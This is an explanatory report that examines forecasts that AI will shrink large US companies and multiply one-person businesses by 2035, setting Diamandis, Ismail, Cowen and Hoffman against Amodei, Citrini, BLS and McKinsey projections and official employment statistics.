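# Forecasts that AI will shrink corporate headcount and multiply one-person businesses by 2035, and how such predictions have fared

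## Companies, employees and one-person businesses: terms and starting figures

Some investors, futurists and economists expect that by about 2035 large companies will employ far fewer people, because artificial intelligence (AI) will do much of the work. They also expect far more people to earn their living from their own tiny businesses.

Large companies could shed staff without one-person businesses multiplying, if the people who left took jobs at hospitals or mid-sized firms or found no work at all. One-person businesses could also multiply while large companies kept everyone, for instance if employees started selling things in the evenings. Checking the forecast therefore requires separate counts of companies, their employees and people who work alone. The official categories for people who work alone overlap but don't match exactly.

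### One designer, several categories

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Provides Resources, Data Tools, Website for Small Businesses* (2026) defines an establishment as a single physical location of a business, and a firm as one or more establishments under the same owner. For example, an advertising agency with 600 staff and one office in each of three cities is one firm with three establishments. A designer on its payroll is an employee. The agency's corporate headcount, meaning the number of people on the payroll of a company or group of companies, is 600.

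Now she resigns, and the agency buys the same designs from her for a monthly fee. She is now a contractor, someone who sells work to a firm without being on its payroll. Corporate headcount falls to 599, though the agency gets the same work as before and AI had no part in the change.

Someone who tells a household survey that running her own business is her main job is self-employed. If the business has no paid employees, it is a one-person business, which US statisticians call a nonemployer business. The Census Bureau counts these businesses from income tax records. According to its page *About the Nonemployer Statistics Program*, a business qualifies with receipts of at least $1,000 a year, or $1 in construction. Some partnerships without a payroll also qualify, so "one-person" is a slight simplification.

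If she had kept her agency job and designed wedding invitations at weekends, the household survey would still count her as an employee, and her invitation business would count as a one-person business once it brought in more than $1,000. If she had instead left the agency and hired an assistant, she would own an employer firm, which is a business with at least one paid employee. It would still be a micro-business, the term for any business with fewer than ten workers, including one-person businesses.

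The official US self-employment figures have left out owners of incorporated businesses since 1967 because, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), those owners are legally employees of their own companies. Once an owner who works alone draws a salary from her corporation, the business also drops out of the one-person count, because it then has a paid employee.

### Where the United States starts from

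Three government offices supply the main figures. The BLS publishes monthly counts of workers and jobs in *The Employment Situation* (2026). The Census Bureau counts businesses, and the Office of Advocacy at the Small Business Administration (SBA), which studies small firms, assembles Census data by firm size in *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026). The business counts run three to four years behind the worker counts, so the figures on company size are for 2022 and mostly predate generative AI.

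| Measure | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in work | 164.2 million | October 2026 | U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Jobs on nonfarm payrolls | 159.3 million | October 2026 | U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Self-employed people, incorporated or not | 16.5 million (10.0% of people in work) | October 2026 | U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| One-person businesses | 30.4 million | 2023 | U.S. Census Bureau |
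| Employer firms | 6.4 million | 2022 | SBA Office of Advocacy |
| Firms with 500 or more employees | 21,041 | 2022 | SBA Office of Advocacy |
| Share of private-sector employees in those firms | 54.1% | 2022 | SBA Office of Advocacy |

The first employment total comes from a survey of households and counts each employed person once. The second comes from employers' payroll records and counts jobs, so a person with two employers is counted twice. It leaves out farm workers and the unincorporated self-employed. When the designer leaves the agency to work for herself without incorporating, payroll jobs fall by one but the number of people in work stays the same. A fall in payroll jobs alone therefore doesn't prove that fewer people are working.

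Payrolls slipped at the end of the year. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) also reported downward revisions of 78,000 for September and October, which leaves the total near 159.2 million. The BLS's ten-year *Employment Projections* (2026) give a third total, 170.3 million jobs in 2025, and count more kinds of work than the payroll survey does.

The 21,041 firms with 500 or more employees make up about 0.3% of employer firms but employ most private-sector staff, roughly 73 million people, or an average of about 3,500 per firm. Far fewer people are self-employed, so even a modest shift from large firms to self-employment would increase their number substantially. If large firms cut a tenth of their staff and all of those people set up alone, some 7 million would join the 16.5 million now self-employed, a rise of more than 40%. If the same 7 million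 went to smaller employers instead, the move would barely change how Americans work.

Counts of employer firms vary more than the table suggests. For 2022, the SBA's source gives 6.4 million with fewer than 500 employees, while another Census program gives 5.53 million, rising to 5.58 million in 2023. *Census Bureau Releases New Data About Characteristics of Employer and Nonemployer Business* (2025) gives a total of 36.4 million businesses of every kind in 2023, which implies about 6 million employers. Each program has its own rules for what to include, so comparisons over time have to use figures from a single program.

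The gap between 30.4 million one-person businesses and 16.5 million self-employed people matters more for the forecast. Some of the self-employed have staff, which excludes their businesses from the one-person count, so at least 13.9 million one-person businesses, close to half, cannot be anyone's main job. Many are sidelines, and some owners have more than one. Their revenue is consistent with this, at nearly $1.8 trillion in 2023, or an average of about $59,000 each before expenses. A forecast that more people will *earn their living* from tiny businesses is therefore a stronger claim than a forecast that the number of tiny businesses will rise.

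Self-employment varies far more between countries than it has within the United States in recent decades. The software vendor Zintego has compiled national figures on its blog that allow a rough comparison. It puts the self-employed at 13.2% of people in work in Canada in 2023, somewhat above the American share, and at 57% in Pakistan. Its figure for Australia, 7.6% in August 2025, covers only independent contractors, a narrower group. A high share doesn't indicate advanced technology, because much self-employment in poorer countries is small farming and street trade, which people take up because there are few jobs with employers.

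### The trend before generative AI

American employment moved towards larger firms for about four decades before generative AI reached the general public in late 2022. Firms with 100 or more employees had 41% of employment in 1978 and 48% in 2019, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Dynamics Statistics Trace Evolution of Job Growth, Employment at U.S. Firms* (2022). The SBA's figures moved the same way. Small firms, those with fewer than 500 employees, had around 50% of private employment in the mid-2000s, according to an older edition of the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and 45.9% in 2022. Only the direction is safe to use, because the levels in the two sources are inconsistent. The SBA's 2022 figure implies that firms with 500 or more employees had 54.1% of private employment, which is more than the Census Bureau's 2019 share for all firms with 100 or more.

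Industries differed a good deal. In retail, the share of employment at firms with 100 or more staff rose from 36% to 62% as big chains displaced small shops. Manufacturing employment shifted towards smaller firms, at least until the last few years of the series. Employment in information, the sector that includes software publishing and telecommunications, also drifted towards smaller firms from the mid-2000s.

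Small firms created 61% of net new jobs between 1995 and 2024, by the SBA's count, yet their share of employment fell. This is partly because when a firm passes 500 employees, all its staff are counted as working for a large firm. There were also fewer young firms each year. They still grew much faster than old ones, but by 2019 firms more than five years old had about 90% of all employees.

Self-employment fell over the same period. Unincorporated self-employed people went from roughly 9% of the workforce in 1980 to 6.2% at the end of 2019, according to *Current Population Survey (CPS)*, a guide to the government's main household survey. Some of that decline came from people incorporating their businesses. According to FloorDaily's *Three in Ten U.S. Jobs Held by Self-Employed and Their Hires*, a trade-press report of Census data, the unincorporated share of workers fell from 8.5% to 6.3%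 between 1990 and 2014, while the incorporated share rose from 2.9% to 3.7%, offsetting about a third of the loss. The two groups together fell from a peak of 12.2% of workers in 1994 to 10% in 2014, and were still at 10% in October 2026.

The pandemic briefly reversed the decline. Outside agriculture, the unincorporated self-employment rate rose from 5.7% in early 2020 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2021, then fell back to 5.8% by the end of 2022, according to U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures.

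The number of one-person businesses almost doubled, from 15.4 million in 1997 to 29.8 million in 2022. It rose every year except 2008, according to the Census Bureau's *Number of U.S. Nonemployers Grew Faster Than Employer Businesses Nearly Every Year* (2025). Between 2012 and 2023 it grew by 2.7% a year, against 1.1% for employer businesses. The share of people who are self-employed stayed flat or fell, and the most likely explanation is that much of the growth in one-person businesses was in sidelines. At 2.7% a year from 2023, the United States would have about 42 million one-person businesses in 2035 without any help from AI, so growth to that level would not by itself show that AI had an effect.

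Just before generative AI arrived, the number of tiny businesses in the country was already growing, but there was no sign of them replacing large employers. For the forecast to come true, a long trend among large companies would have to reverse, and the growth in tiny businesses would have to speed up and extend to people's main jobs.

### What AI changes about staffing

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code in response to requests in ordinary language. An AI agent is software that can take several steps toward a goal set by a person. It can open files, search the web, run programs and correct its own errors before anyone looks at the result.

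At the designer's old agency, a generative tool can produce the first draft of an advertisement in a few minutes instead of a morning. An AI agent could start from the client's brief, make a version for each website the client uses, file them all and draft the invoice. That work used to pass from the copywriter to the designer to a production assistant to accounts, with somebody chasing each of them. The agency might then employ fewer people, or it might keep its staff and take on more clients, particularly if cheaper advertisements lead more businesses to buy them.

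The designer working alone never had a production assistant or an accounts department, and could not have paid for them. Software that does a passable version of their work lets her take on jobs that used to need an agency. Tools that help a large firm do without her can therefore also help her work for herself.

Neither effect follows automatically from what the software can do. The BLS expects generative AI to limit demand for some jobs in arts, design and media, and expects office and administrative support to lose more jobs than any other occupational group by 2035, partly because of automation. But its economists point out that an occupation consists of many tasks. Software can take over some of them and change the mix without eliminating the job, and employers often need years to work out how to reorganize the remaining work.

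About a quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The SBA's figure for September 2024 to August 2025, also from a Census survey, was 7.6%. The two figures may be based on different questions, so the increase is only a rough measure of how fast AI use is growing. In the earlier period, use was highest among businesses with more than 250 employees, at 11.4%, followed by those with fewer than five, at 8.2%. The survey covers only businesses that have employees, so there is no figure for people who work alone.

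## The forecast that companies shrink and one-person businesses multiply

### The forecast in its holders' words

In *The Organizational Singularity Is Here*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Metatrends, XPRIZE founder Peter Diamandis expects companies to become "four to five times more numerous but 75-80% smaller". AI agents would take over customer service, marketing, scheduling, invoicing and compliance, while the owner would keep strategy, creative direction and client relationships. He says some people already run operations alone that used to need teams of 50, 100 or even 200, but he doesn't name any of them.

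Diamandis tries to reconcile two predictions he quotes. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen dismisses stories of AI job losses as fake, while Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to replace most white-collar workers. Diamandis thinks both are right because "AI destroys jobs but creates businesses." Salaried jobs with benefits would disappear, and contractors and solo operators would do the work instead.

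Salim Ismail, who appears with Diamandis on the podcast *Moonshots* and founded the training company OpenExO, goes further on headcount. *The Organizational Singularity*, his slides for a talk of 24 August 2026, describes a "2036 firm" with 50 people where a 2024 firm had 500. He expects it to do ten times as much work. That would make each person a hundred times as productive, which is probably where his phrase "100x more performant" comes from.

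Ismail expects companies to shrink by moving work to a new team, not by cutting every department. OpenExO's *Organizational Singularity Summary* (2026) describes a company that starts a team of three to five people with AI agents, outside the normal structure and reporting to the chief executive. Work moves to this team one process at a time, and the old organization shrinks as the new one grows. The company survives mainly as an "accountability shell", a legal entity with named people who answer for decisions, because nobody can hold software responsible.

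Ismail's account of middle managers changed within five months. In the March summary, AI would do about 90% of their work, which is mostly coordination, passing on information and approvals, and the managers would move up to handling exceptions and exercising judgment. By August Ismail was calling that promise "a category error dressed as opportunity" and describing the middle 60% of staff, the coordinators and process managers, as "the honest crisis". On Diamandis's account, many of the people starting businesses would come from this group.

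The economist Tyler Cowen made a milder forecast in a 2023 Bloomberg column, "AI Could Spell the End of Big Business". He defined a big business as one with more than 1,000 employees. Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, had 11 full-time staff, and OpenAI had about 375 by one estimate, while Meta had more than 60,000. These headcounts are weak evidence about what AI does to established companies, since most young companies have few employees, and Cowen expected OpenAI to hire more. He made an exception for companies like Starbucks, with around 400,000 employees, which may not be able to automate their core work.

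Cowen expects many of the people who leave big companies to find jobs in growing sectors such as elder care, where employers tend to be small and local, rather than to work for themselves. He repeated the point in 2025 in *Small teams, big dreams*, which predicts more companies and much leaner ones, and lists jobs in clinical trials, energy, carpentry and gardening for everyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had predicted a billion-dollar company with a single human employee, but Cowen thought two to five people more likely. An economy full of small employers would fit Cowen's forecast even if self-employment never rose.

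### Which parts carry a date

None of these forecasters names 2035. Diamandis dates only his optimistic forecast, net job creation "by 2030". He says companies will shrink "soon", and his sentence about their number and size gives no year, though it comes a few lines after the 2030 forecast. Ismail gives 2036 for his firm of 50. He expects a hard transition between 2026 and 2031, when companies will be paying for both the old organization and the new one. Cowen wrote in 2023 of the "not-too-distant future", and in 2025 thought that a tiny company with AI doing most of the work might be two or three years away.

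According to Frey (2026), another futurist, Ismail projects that an AI-native firm in 2036 will outperform its traditional counterpart a hundredfold. This implies that traditional firms will still exist then, so the firm of 50 may describe the leading companies rather than the average one.

The year 2034 is better known, but its origin is less clear. In the summer of 2024, the entrepreneur and investor Neal Taparia posted a video of LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman on X and wrote that Hoffman's latest prediction was that the 9-to-5 job would be extinct by 2034. The post was viewed by 1.3 million people. Combs (2024), in *9 to 5 jobs are evolving, but their demise is exaggerated*, identified the footage as an old interview, while The Currency's *Working nine to five will be dead in a decade* described it as a compilation of several interviews.

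Singh, in *LinkedIn co-founder predicts the end of 9-to-5 jobs by 2034*, quotes the video at some length. In the video, Hoffman says people may work in several industries, may not do much of their work as employees, and may have "two or three gigs". He also talks of opportunity, productivity and uncertainty. He mentions no year in the quoted passages, although Singh's headline gives 2034 as his date. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, also attributed the date to Hoffman and called the clip newly released.

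Another version of the prediction has a different date. According to SUCCESS's *LinkedIn Co-Founder Reid Hoffman Predicted the Majority of Traditional 9-5s Might Disappear* (2024), Hoffman said in 2017 that most jobs would be flexible within 30 years, which would mean 2047. The year 2034 is ten years after Taparia's post and would be an odd choice for someone speaking in 2017, so Taparia or whoever edited the video probably added it.

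In Every's *Transcript* (2026), a podcast interview, Dan Shipper put the 2034 prediction to Hoffman as a quotation from 2017. Hoffman didn't dispute the year and said "we're still on track", but he gave the prediction a much looser meaning. He said people will manage their careers the way entrepreneurs do, and may work 120 hours one week and 10 the next while their software tools run in parallel. This "doesn't mean everyone is going to start companies", he added. An employee with irregular hours and a few AI agents would fit this version, so it is almost no help in estimating how many one-person businesses there will be.

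Hoffman later commented more directly on company size. Shah (2026), in *15 people with AI can now compete with 150 without it*, reports Hoffman's view that small teams share an understanding of their work that big organizations struggle to match, and that AI amplifies this advantage. The ratio of 15 to 150 is the same as Ismail's 50 to 500, but Hoffman was comparing present-day teams and did not forecast employment.

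Jay Zagorsky, who teaches at Boston University's business school, told Combs that cleaners and air traffic controllers will go on working fixed shifts whatever Silicon Valley predicts. He expects some new 9-to-5 jobs too, because busy, well-paid people hire others to cook, clean and look after their children. He also gave a reason for smaller payrolls that doesn't involve technology. Most countries tax pay but not benefits, so employers compete for staff with health cover and pensions. These benefits make each extra employee more expensive, so companies prefer to have fewer people working longer hours.

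### Five premises

The forecast that AI will both shrink large companies and lead many more people to make a living from their own businesses depends on five claims being true. Each forecaster argues for some of them and assumes others.

| Premise | Diamandis | Ismail | Cowen | Hoffman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces the support staff an independent worker once needed | Argues | Argues, for small teams | Argues | Argues, for small teams |
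| Dealing with outsiders gets cheaper | Argues | Argues | Doesn't rely on it | Doesn't rely on it |
| Large firms can cut staff without losing output | Argues | Argues | Argues, with exceptions | Implies |
| Displaced people start businesses | Assumes | Urges people to do it | Expects most to find other jobs | Says not everyone will |
| Customers buy from those businesses | Assumes | Assumes | Argues that people will still want human work | Doesn't discuss |

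The case for the first premise is good, at least for office work. Cowen now prepares for podcast interviews in half the time, and he describes a colleague who drafted a ten-page research brief with AI in under two hours. Diamandis compares $200 a month for AI subscriptions with $20,000 a month for salaries. But the same Metatrends essay approvingly quotes the investor Dave Blundin, who told his team to aim for AI spending equal to payroll by the end of the year. If competing requires that much, a person working alone on a $200 subscription will face companies that spend thousands of dollars on AI for every employee.

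Diamandis and Ismail base the second premise on economist Ronald Coase's 1937 theory that firms exist because organizing work inside them can cost less than buying it on the market. Both say AI has made the theory obsolete. Ismail's organization, OpenExO, shows how a company can rely on outsiders. In the slides for another 2026 talk, also titled *The Organizational Singularity*, he says it has fewer than 15 core people, alongside 690 certified consultants and 327 certified coaches. The slides don't show how many of the consultants and coaches make a living from this work. His main example of falling costs, though, is a company that no longer needs 200 people to manage its internal flow of information. That saving helps large firms too, and economists disagree about whether cheaper coordination makes firms smaller or larger.

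These sources offer little evidence for the third premise. Diamandis writes that companies are "shedding 50%+ of staff" but names none. Ismail has better data, though for now they count against the premise. Before his August talk, 136 founders and chief executives scored their own companies out of ten on several measures. The average score for how far AI could make decisions by itself was 3.4, with thirty-five respondents giving their company a 1 and none giving a 9. People who sign up for a talk about rebuilding their company around AI are presumably keener on it than most, so the average company would probably score lower.

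Frey supports Ismail's thesis, but one of his examples works against it. A start-up called e4n buys local IT service businesses and runs their back offices centrally with AI agents. Frey expects the same approach to spread to bookkeepers, insurance agencies and heating contractors. Those businesses may well end up with fewer staff, but they would become part of a larger company, so the number of firms would fall.

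The premise that displaced people will start businesses has the least support. Diamandis quotes Ismail's advice to build a company rather than get a job, since it takes only "desire, purpose, and the willingness to start". But Diamandis also divides workers into "Orchestrators", who run fleets of AI agents, and "the Displaced", who wait for government help that comes too late, and he never estimates the size of either group. One reader commented that ten million lost white-collar jobs would not turn into ten million AI-run small businesses, because most people would struggle even to think of a suitable idea. Another doubted that everyone who loses an office job has the skills or inclination to make a profit alone. These are only readers' opinions, but Diamandis does not explain how displaced workers would become business owners.

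Frey gives a more concrete example, an accountant who loses routine tax work to software and becomes a part-time finance chief for fifteen companies. If every employer firm in the United States hired such a person, there would be work for roughly 430,000 of them. In practice, many firms already have someone doing the job, and the smallest can't afford to hire one.

One of Diamandis's readers worried that even 8% unemployment would cut spending sharply, just when all the new businesses needed customers. Diamandis's implicit answer is fast growth, and he quotes Elon Musk's view that the economy could be growing at double-digit rates within 12 to 18 months. Growth would help, but none of the forecasters deals with the further difficulty that the better AI is at replacing support staff, the less some customers will need to buy. If AI lets a designer produce wedding invitations without a production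 assistant, it may also let the couple produce them without a designer. Cowen comes closest to an answer when he notes that diners often prefer a waiter to ordering on a tablet, although most waiters are employees.

### Firms times average size

Diamandis's two ranges can be checked against each other because total employment equals the number of companies multiplied by their average size. A company that shrinks by 75% is 0.25 times its old size, and one that shrinks by 80% is 0.20 times its old size.

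| | Average size falls 75% | Average size falls 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Four times as many companies | 4 × 0.25 = 1.00 (no change) | 4 × 0.20 = 0.80 (20% fewer jobs) |
| Five times as many companies | 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 (25% more jobs) | 5 × 0.20 = 1.00 (no change) |

Only one of the four corners gives the net job creation that Diamandis predicts. US private employers have around 135 million employees, so his ranges cover anything from about 27 million fewer jobs to 34 million more, and small differences in the inputs decide between a large loss and a large gain. If average company size falls by a share *c*, the number of companies has to multiply by 1/(1 − *c*) to keep employment level. Ismail's cut from 500 people to 50 would require ten times as many companies, but he doesn't predict how many there will be. If every American firm with 500 or more employees made the same 90% cut, some 66 million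 people would have to find other work.

Diamandis also writes at the start of his essay that entrepreneurs will launch five times as many startups, and near the end that there will be four to five times as many companies. The total number of companies would rise more slowly than the number launched each year. Suppose that 8% of companies close each year and new ones exactly replace them. If the number of startups then jumped fivefold and stayed there, the country would have about 3.1 times as many companies after nine years and four times as many after nearly 17. If average company size fell by 75–80% within those nine years, employment would fall by 22–38%. Only a much larger increase in startups, or a slower decline in company size, would avoid that.

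The forecast also depends on what counts as a company. If Diamandis means employer firms, the number in the United States would rise from 6.4 million to between 26 and 32 million, and their average size would fall from about 21 employees to four or five. Those would be micro-businesses with a few staff, much as Cowen imagines them, and few would be one-person businesses. If he means businesses of every kind, the number would rise from 36.4 million to between 146 and 182 million, or roughly one for each of the country's 164 million workers, including nurses, teachers and police officers. His line that future jobs will "look like businesses" suggests the second reading, but only the first could plausibly happen within a decade.

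Even on the first reading, average company size can fall without any company cutting staff. If a town's only company has 100 employees, and four residents without jobs open businesses that each hire one person from outside the town, the town then has five companies with an average of 20.8 employees. Companies are five times as numerous and 79% smaller on average, almost exactly as Diamandis predicts, but nobody has lost a job. Statisticians call this a composition effect, because the average changed when new firms were added to it. His separate claim that companies "will shrink to 20% of their current size" is the one to test, since it concerns companies that already exist.

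### What the forecasters sell

Ismail ended his August talk by offering ten companies places in a coaching program at $7,500 a month. The program would start from the scores they had just given themselves. Diamandis invests in start-ups and runs a membership community for entrepreneurs and executives. Hoffman is a venture capitalist and was an early investor in Airbnb. Cowen has less at stake, although Kyndryl, which published his 2025 essay, sells IT services to large companies.

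These interests are a good reason to be wary of the examples, since a consultant has little to gain from describing clients who rebuilt their company around AI and did worse. OpenExO says more than 80% of AI initiatives fail, but it attributes the failures to companies adding AI to their existing structure, which is the mistake its program is meant to fix.

None of this makes the forecast false, because someone who sincerely believed that tiny AI companies would beat large ones would also invest in them and charge for advice on how to become one. Ismail also doesn't always tell his audience what sells. In a 2026 talk he said that "AI does NOT take all the jobs", and in August he warned that profits would get worse before they got better.

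## The rival forecasts: lost jobs without a business boom, or slow growth in ordinary employment

Diamandis quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on the end of white-collar work, then adds his own prediction of new businesses. Amodei's forecast alone ends with people out of work, which makes it a rival to Diamandis's. In a quite different rival forecast, US government statisticians project slow employment growth to 2035, with nearly all the new jobs going to employees rather than the self-employed.

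### Fewer jobs and fewer customers

Amodei's best-known forecast appeared in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in May 2025. In the reporters' words, AI could "wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs". Amodei thought this might raise unemployment to 10–20%. He gave a window of one to five years, which puts the deadline between May 2026 and May 2030.

Amodei's later wording is milder. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that AI could "displace half of all entry-level white collar jobs" over the same period, and later described those jobs as "being disrupted". The restatement doesn't include an unemployment rate. An analyst whose job AI displaces might find another within weeks, so the newer forecast could come true while unemployment stayed low.

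Amodei's forecast conflicts with Diamandis's on unemployment. People who work for themselves count as employed, so unemployment of 10–20% would mean millions of people with neither a job nor a business. With 164.2 million people in work and unemployment at its June 2026 rate of 4.2%, reaching that range would take roughly 10 to 27 million more unemployed people. If all of them worked for themselves instead, the number of self-employed Americans would rise from 16.5 million to between 26 and 44 million.

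Amodei doesn't expect the labor market to recover in the usual way. In the past, he argues, machines took over part of a job and people did more of the rest. A farmer whose machines did 90% of the work could do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. When machines took over nearly all the farm work, people moved to factories and later to offices. AI is different, in his view, because it is improving quickly at many kinds of thinking at once. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law need similar abilities, so someone who lost one could normally move to another, but not if AI took all three. AI companies also look for each model's weaknesses and train the next one to remove them, which gives people less time to specialize in what AI can't do.

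His argument is about jobs, but it applies to self-employment too. A laid-off analyst who opens a one-person research business is selling the same abilities her employer just stopped paying for.

Amodei's view of large companies is close to that of Diamandis and Ismail. He thinks that if established firms are slow to adopt AI, "much less labor-intensive startups" may take their place. He expects this to be good for economic growth but bad for workers. Average company size would fall, but there wouldn't be enough new companies to keep total employment from falling.

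Amodei's position has varied since then. At a press briefing in May 2026 he cited the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because they made coal cheaper to use. On this view, cheaper legal work could mean more work for lawyers. But this kind of adjustment takes time, and Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei undercut the idea almost immediately by saying that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies. In June he suggested that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

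Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, is more relaxed. He wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect AI to make unemployment "noticeably higher a year from now". His main reason, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, is that there is no occupation on the US Labor Department's list in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, handles every task. McCrory's forecast runs only to mid-2027, so both men could still be right.

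Amodei says little about who would buy from new businesses. That question is central to *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a memo that the investment research firm Citrini Research published in February 2026 but wrote as if looking back from June 2028. In the story, US unemployment has by then reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak. Citrini calls the memo "a scenario, not a prediction" and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

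In the scenario, companies lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on AI. Laid-off workers spend less, so businesses that sell to consumers lose revenue and protect their profits by buying more AI and cutting more staff. Citrini's example is a company that cuts its annual spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. The AI industry keeps growing while households lose $30 million in pay. The damage is large because the layoffs hit well-paid people. The top tenth of earners account for more than half of US consumer spending, and Citrini assumes that a 2% fall in white-collar employment would cut spending on non-essentials by 3–4%.

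Anyone who started a one-person business in this economy would have fewer customers and more competitors. Citrini imagines dozens of new food-delivery apps, each of which one competent developer could launch in weeks. The apps attract drivers by giving them 90–95% of the delivery fee, customers' AI agents check every app for the lowest price, and profit margins fall to almost nothing. Because cheap software makes it easy to start a business, it also makes it hard to earn a living from one, a problem Diamandis and Ismail don't address.

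Citrini also describes a product manager who loses a $180,000 job, searches for six months and ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. US statistics would count her as a one-person business. The number of one-person businesses could therefore rise in Citrini's scenario too, but she is not the kind of entrepreneur Diamandis has in mind.

The scenario is weakest on what happens to the money that companies save. The company in Citrini's example cuts its total spending by $15 million. If competition forces it to pass that on as lower prices, its customers have $15 million more to spend elsewhere, perhaps at small businesses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*, raises this objection and notes that past productivity gains tended to move spending into new industries. Citrini's scenario works only if most of the gains go to people who already own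 AI infrastructure, and stay with them. In its delivery-app example, however, drivers keep more of each fee and customers pay less. But layoffs cut incomes at once and prices may take years to follow, so a few bad years are more plausible than an endless spiral.

### Whether the past is still a guide

How quickly any of this could happen depends partly on how quickly AI improves. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario "AI 2027", has brought its dates forward at least three times this year. In spring it was forecasting the arrival of an "Automated Coder", which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point where a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. One forecaster moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and another from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group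 shortened its timelines slightly again in its Q2 update.

The group's "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026 went much further. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab.

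These are forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and they contain no employment figures. Even the Automated Coder is defined by whether a company would give up its engineers before its AI, and a company that would do so may still want both. But if the dates are anywhere near right, the speed at which offices adopted computers or the internet may be a poor guide to the next nine years.

Economists who accept fast AI progress disagree about whether it will cause mass job losses. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of accurate prediction. The sample included 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters, according to Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast*. The median respondent in every group expected big advances in AI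 by 2030, economic growth of about 2.5% a year, and only a small fall in the share of adults working or looking for work, about what an aging population would cause anyway.

Karger and colleagues then asked for forecasts assuming rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030 and outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal and clerical worker. Under that assumption, experts expected the share of adults in the labor force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of the drop, or around 10 million lost jobs, to AI. That loss is at the bottom of the range that Amodei's unemployment figures imply, and it would take two decades longer.

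Most of the disagreement among experts came from what they thought highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less of it from how soon they expected such AI to arrive. So shorter timelines alone might not persuade economists of Amodei's view, although they would make his scenario harder to dismiss. In the survey, which came out eight months before the AI Futures Project's November update, economists gave rapid progress by 2030 only about a 14% chance.

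The survey's scenarios are a problem for Diamandis too, because many displaced office workers would be selling freelance work. The researchers measured AI progress partly by the freelance work it could take over, and even in their "moderate" scenario AI can do almost any freelance software job that would take an experienced person five days.

### Slow growth, mostly on payrolls

The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects that total employment will grow 3.5%, from 170.3 million jobs in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035, compared with 10.9% over the previous decade. Private healthcare and social assistance would supply more than a third of the 5.9 million added jobs. The slowdown comes largely from an aging population, and Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* mentions lower immigration as another likely cause.

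The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects little growth in self-employment, from 9.82 million workers in 2025 to 9.97 million in 2035, an increase of about 152,000. It expects the self-employed share of all jobs to slip from 5.8% to 5.7%, and about 97% of new jobs to be wage and salary jobs. A year earlier, the BLS expected slightly faster growth in self-employment, of 2.2% between 2024 and 2034, according to *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026).

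Like the other official figures, this one leaves out owners who have incorporated, because the BLS counts them as wage and salary workers. If a million laid-off managers each set up a corporation and drew a salary from it, the BLS would record a million new payroll jobs.

The BLS doesn't project jobs by company size. Its closest category is management of companies and enterprises, which consists largely of corporate head offices. It projects that employment there will grow by 4.1%, from 2.62 million to 2.73 million, slightly faster than employment as a whole. Ismail, by contrast, expects head-office coordinators to be among the first to lose their jobs.

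The BLS's projection of 176.2 million jobs is not evidence against Amodei, because the BLS's method rules out the outcome he fears. Its economists project how many people will want to work, assume full employment in the final year, and spread the resulting total across industries and occupations. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, the BLS would project higher output and the same number of jobs.

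The method also assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. The BLS says that its projections are "not intended to be a forecast", and that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than in the past, as the AI Futures Project expects.

The BLS does adjust its projections for AI in occupations where its economists see convincing evidence. They project 752,100 fewer office and administrative jobs by 2035, a fall of 4%. In the 2024–34 round, they expected the number of claims adjusters to fall by 5.1%, because software can now estimate damage from photographs, and the number of graphic designers to grow by only 2.1%. The BLS keeps these adjustments cautious because, it argues, technology has usually displaced workers more slowly than technologists expected.

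The McKinsey Global Institute tried to estimate AI's effect directly. Its report *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that automation could remove work equivalent to about 36 million US jobs over the next decade, while growth creates demand for more than 40 million. About 11 million workers in declining occupations might need to move to new ones, with a range of 6 to 16 million depending on how fast employers adopt automation and how that affects their need for staff.

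The net gain of just over 4 million is the small difference between two very large estimates. If growth created 10% fewer jobs than McKinsey expects, the gain would disappear. McKinsey describes the figures as "model outputs", and the model includes several hopeful assumptions. It assumes that automating part of someone's work doesn't remove a whole job, that rising living standards and an aging population increase demand for care, and that the AI boom creates work in construction and technology. It also assumes that AI, like earlier technologies, creates new jobs that nobody can yet imagine. Amodei disputes this last assumption because he expects AI to be good at the new jobs too.

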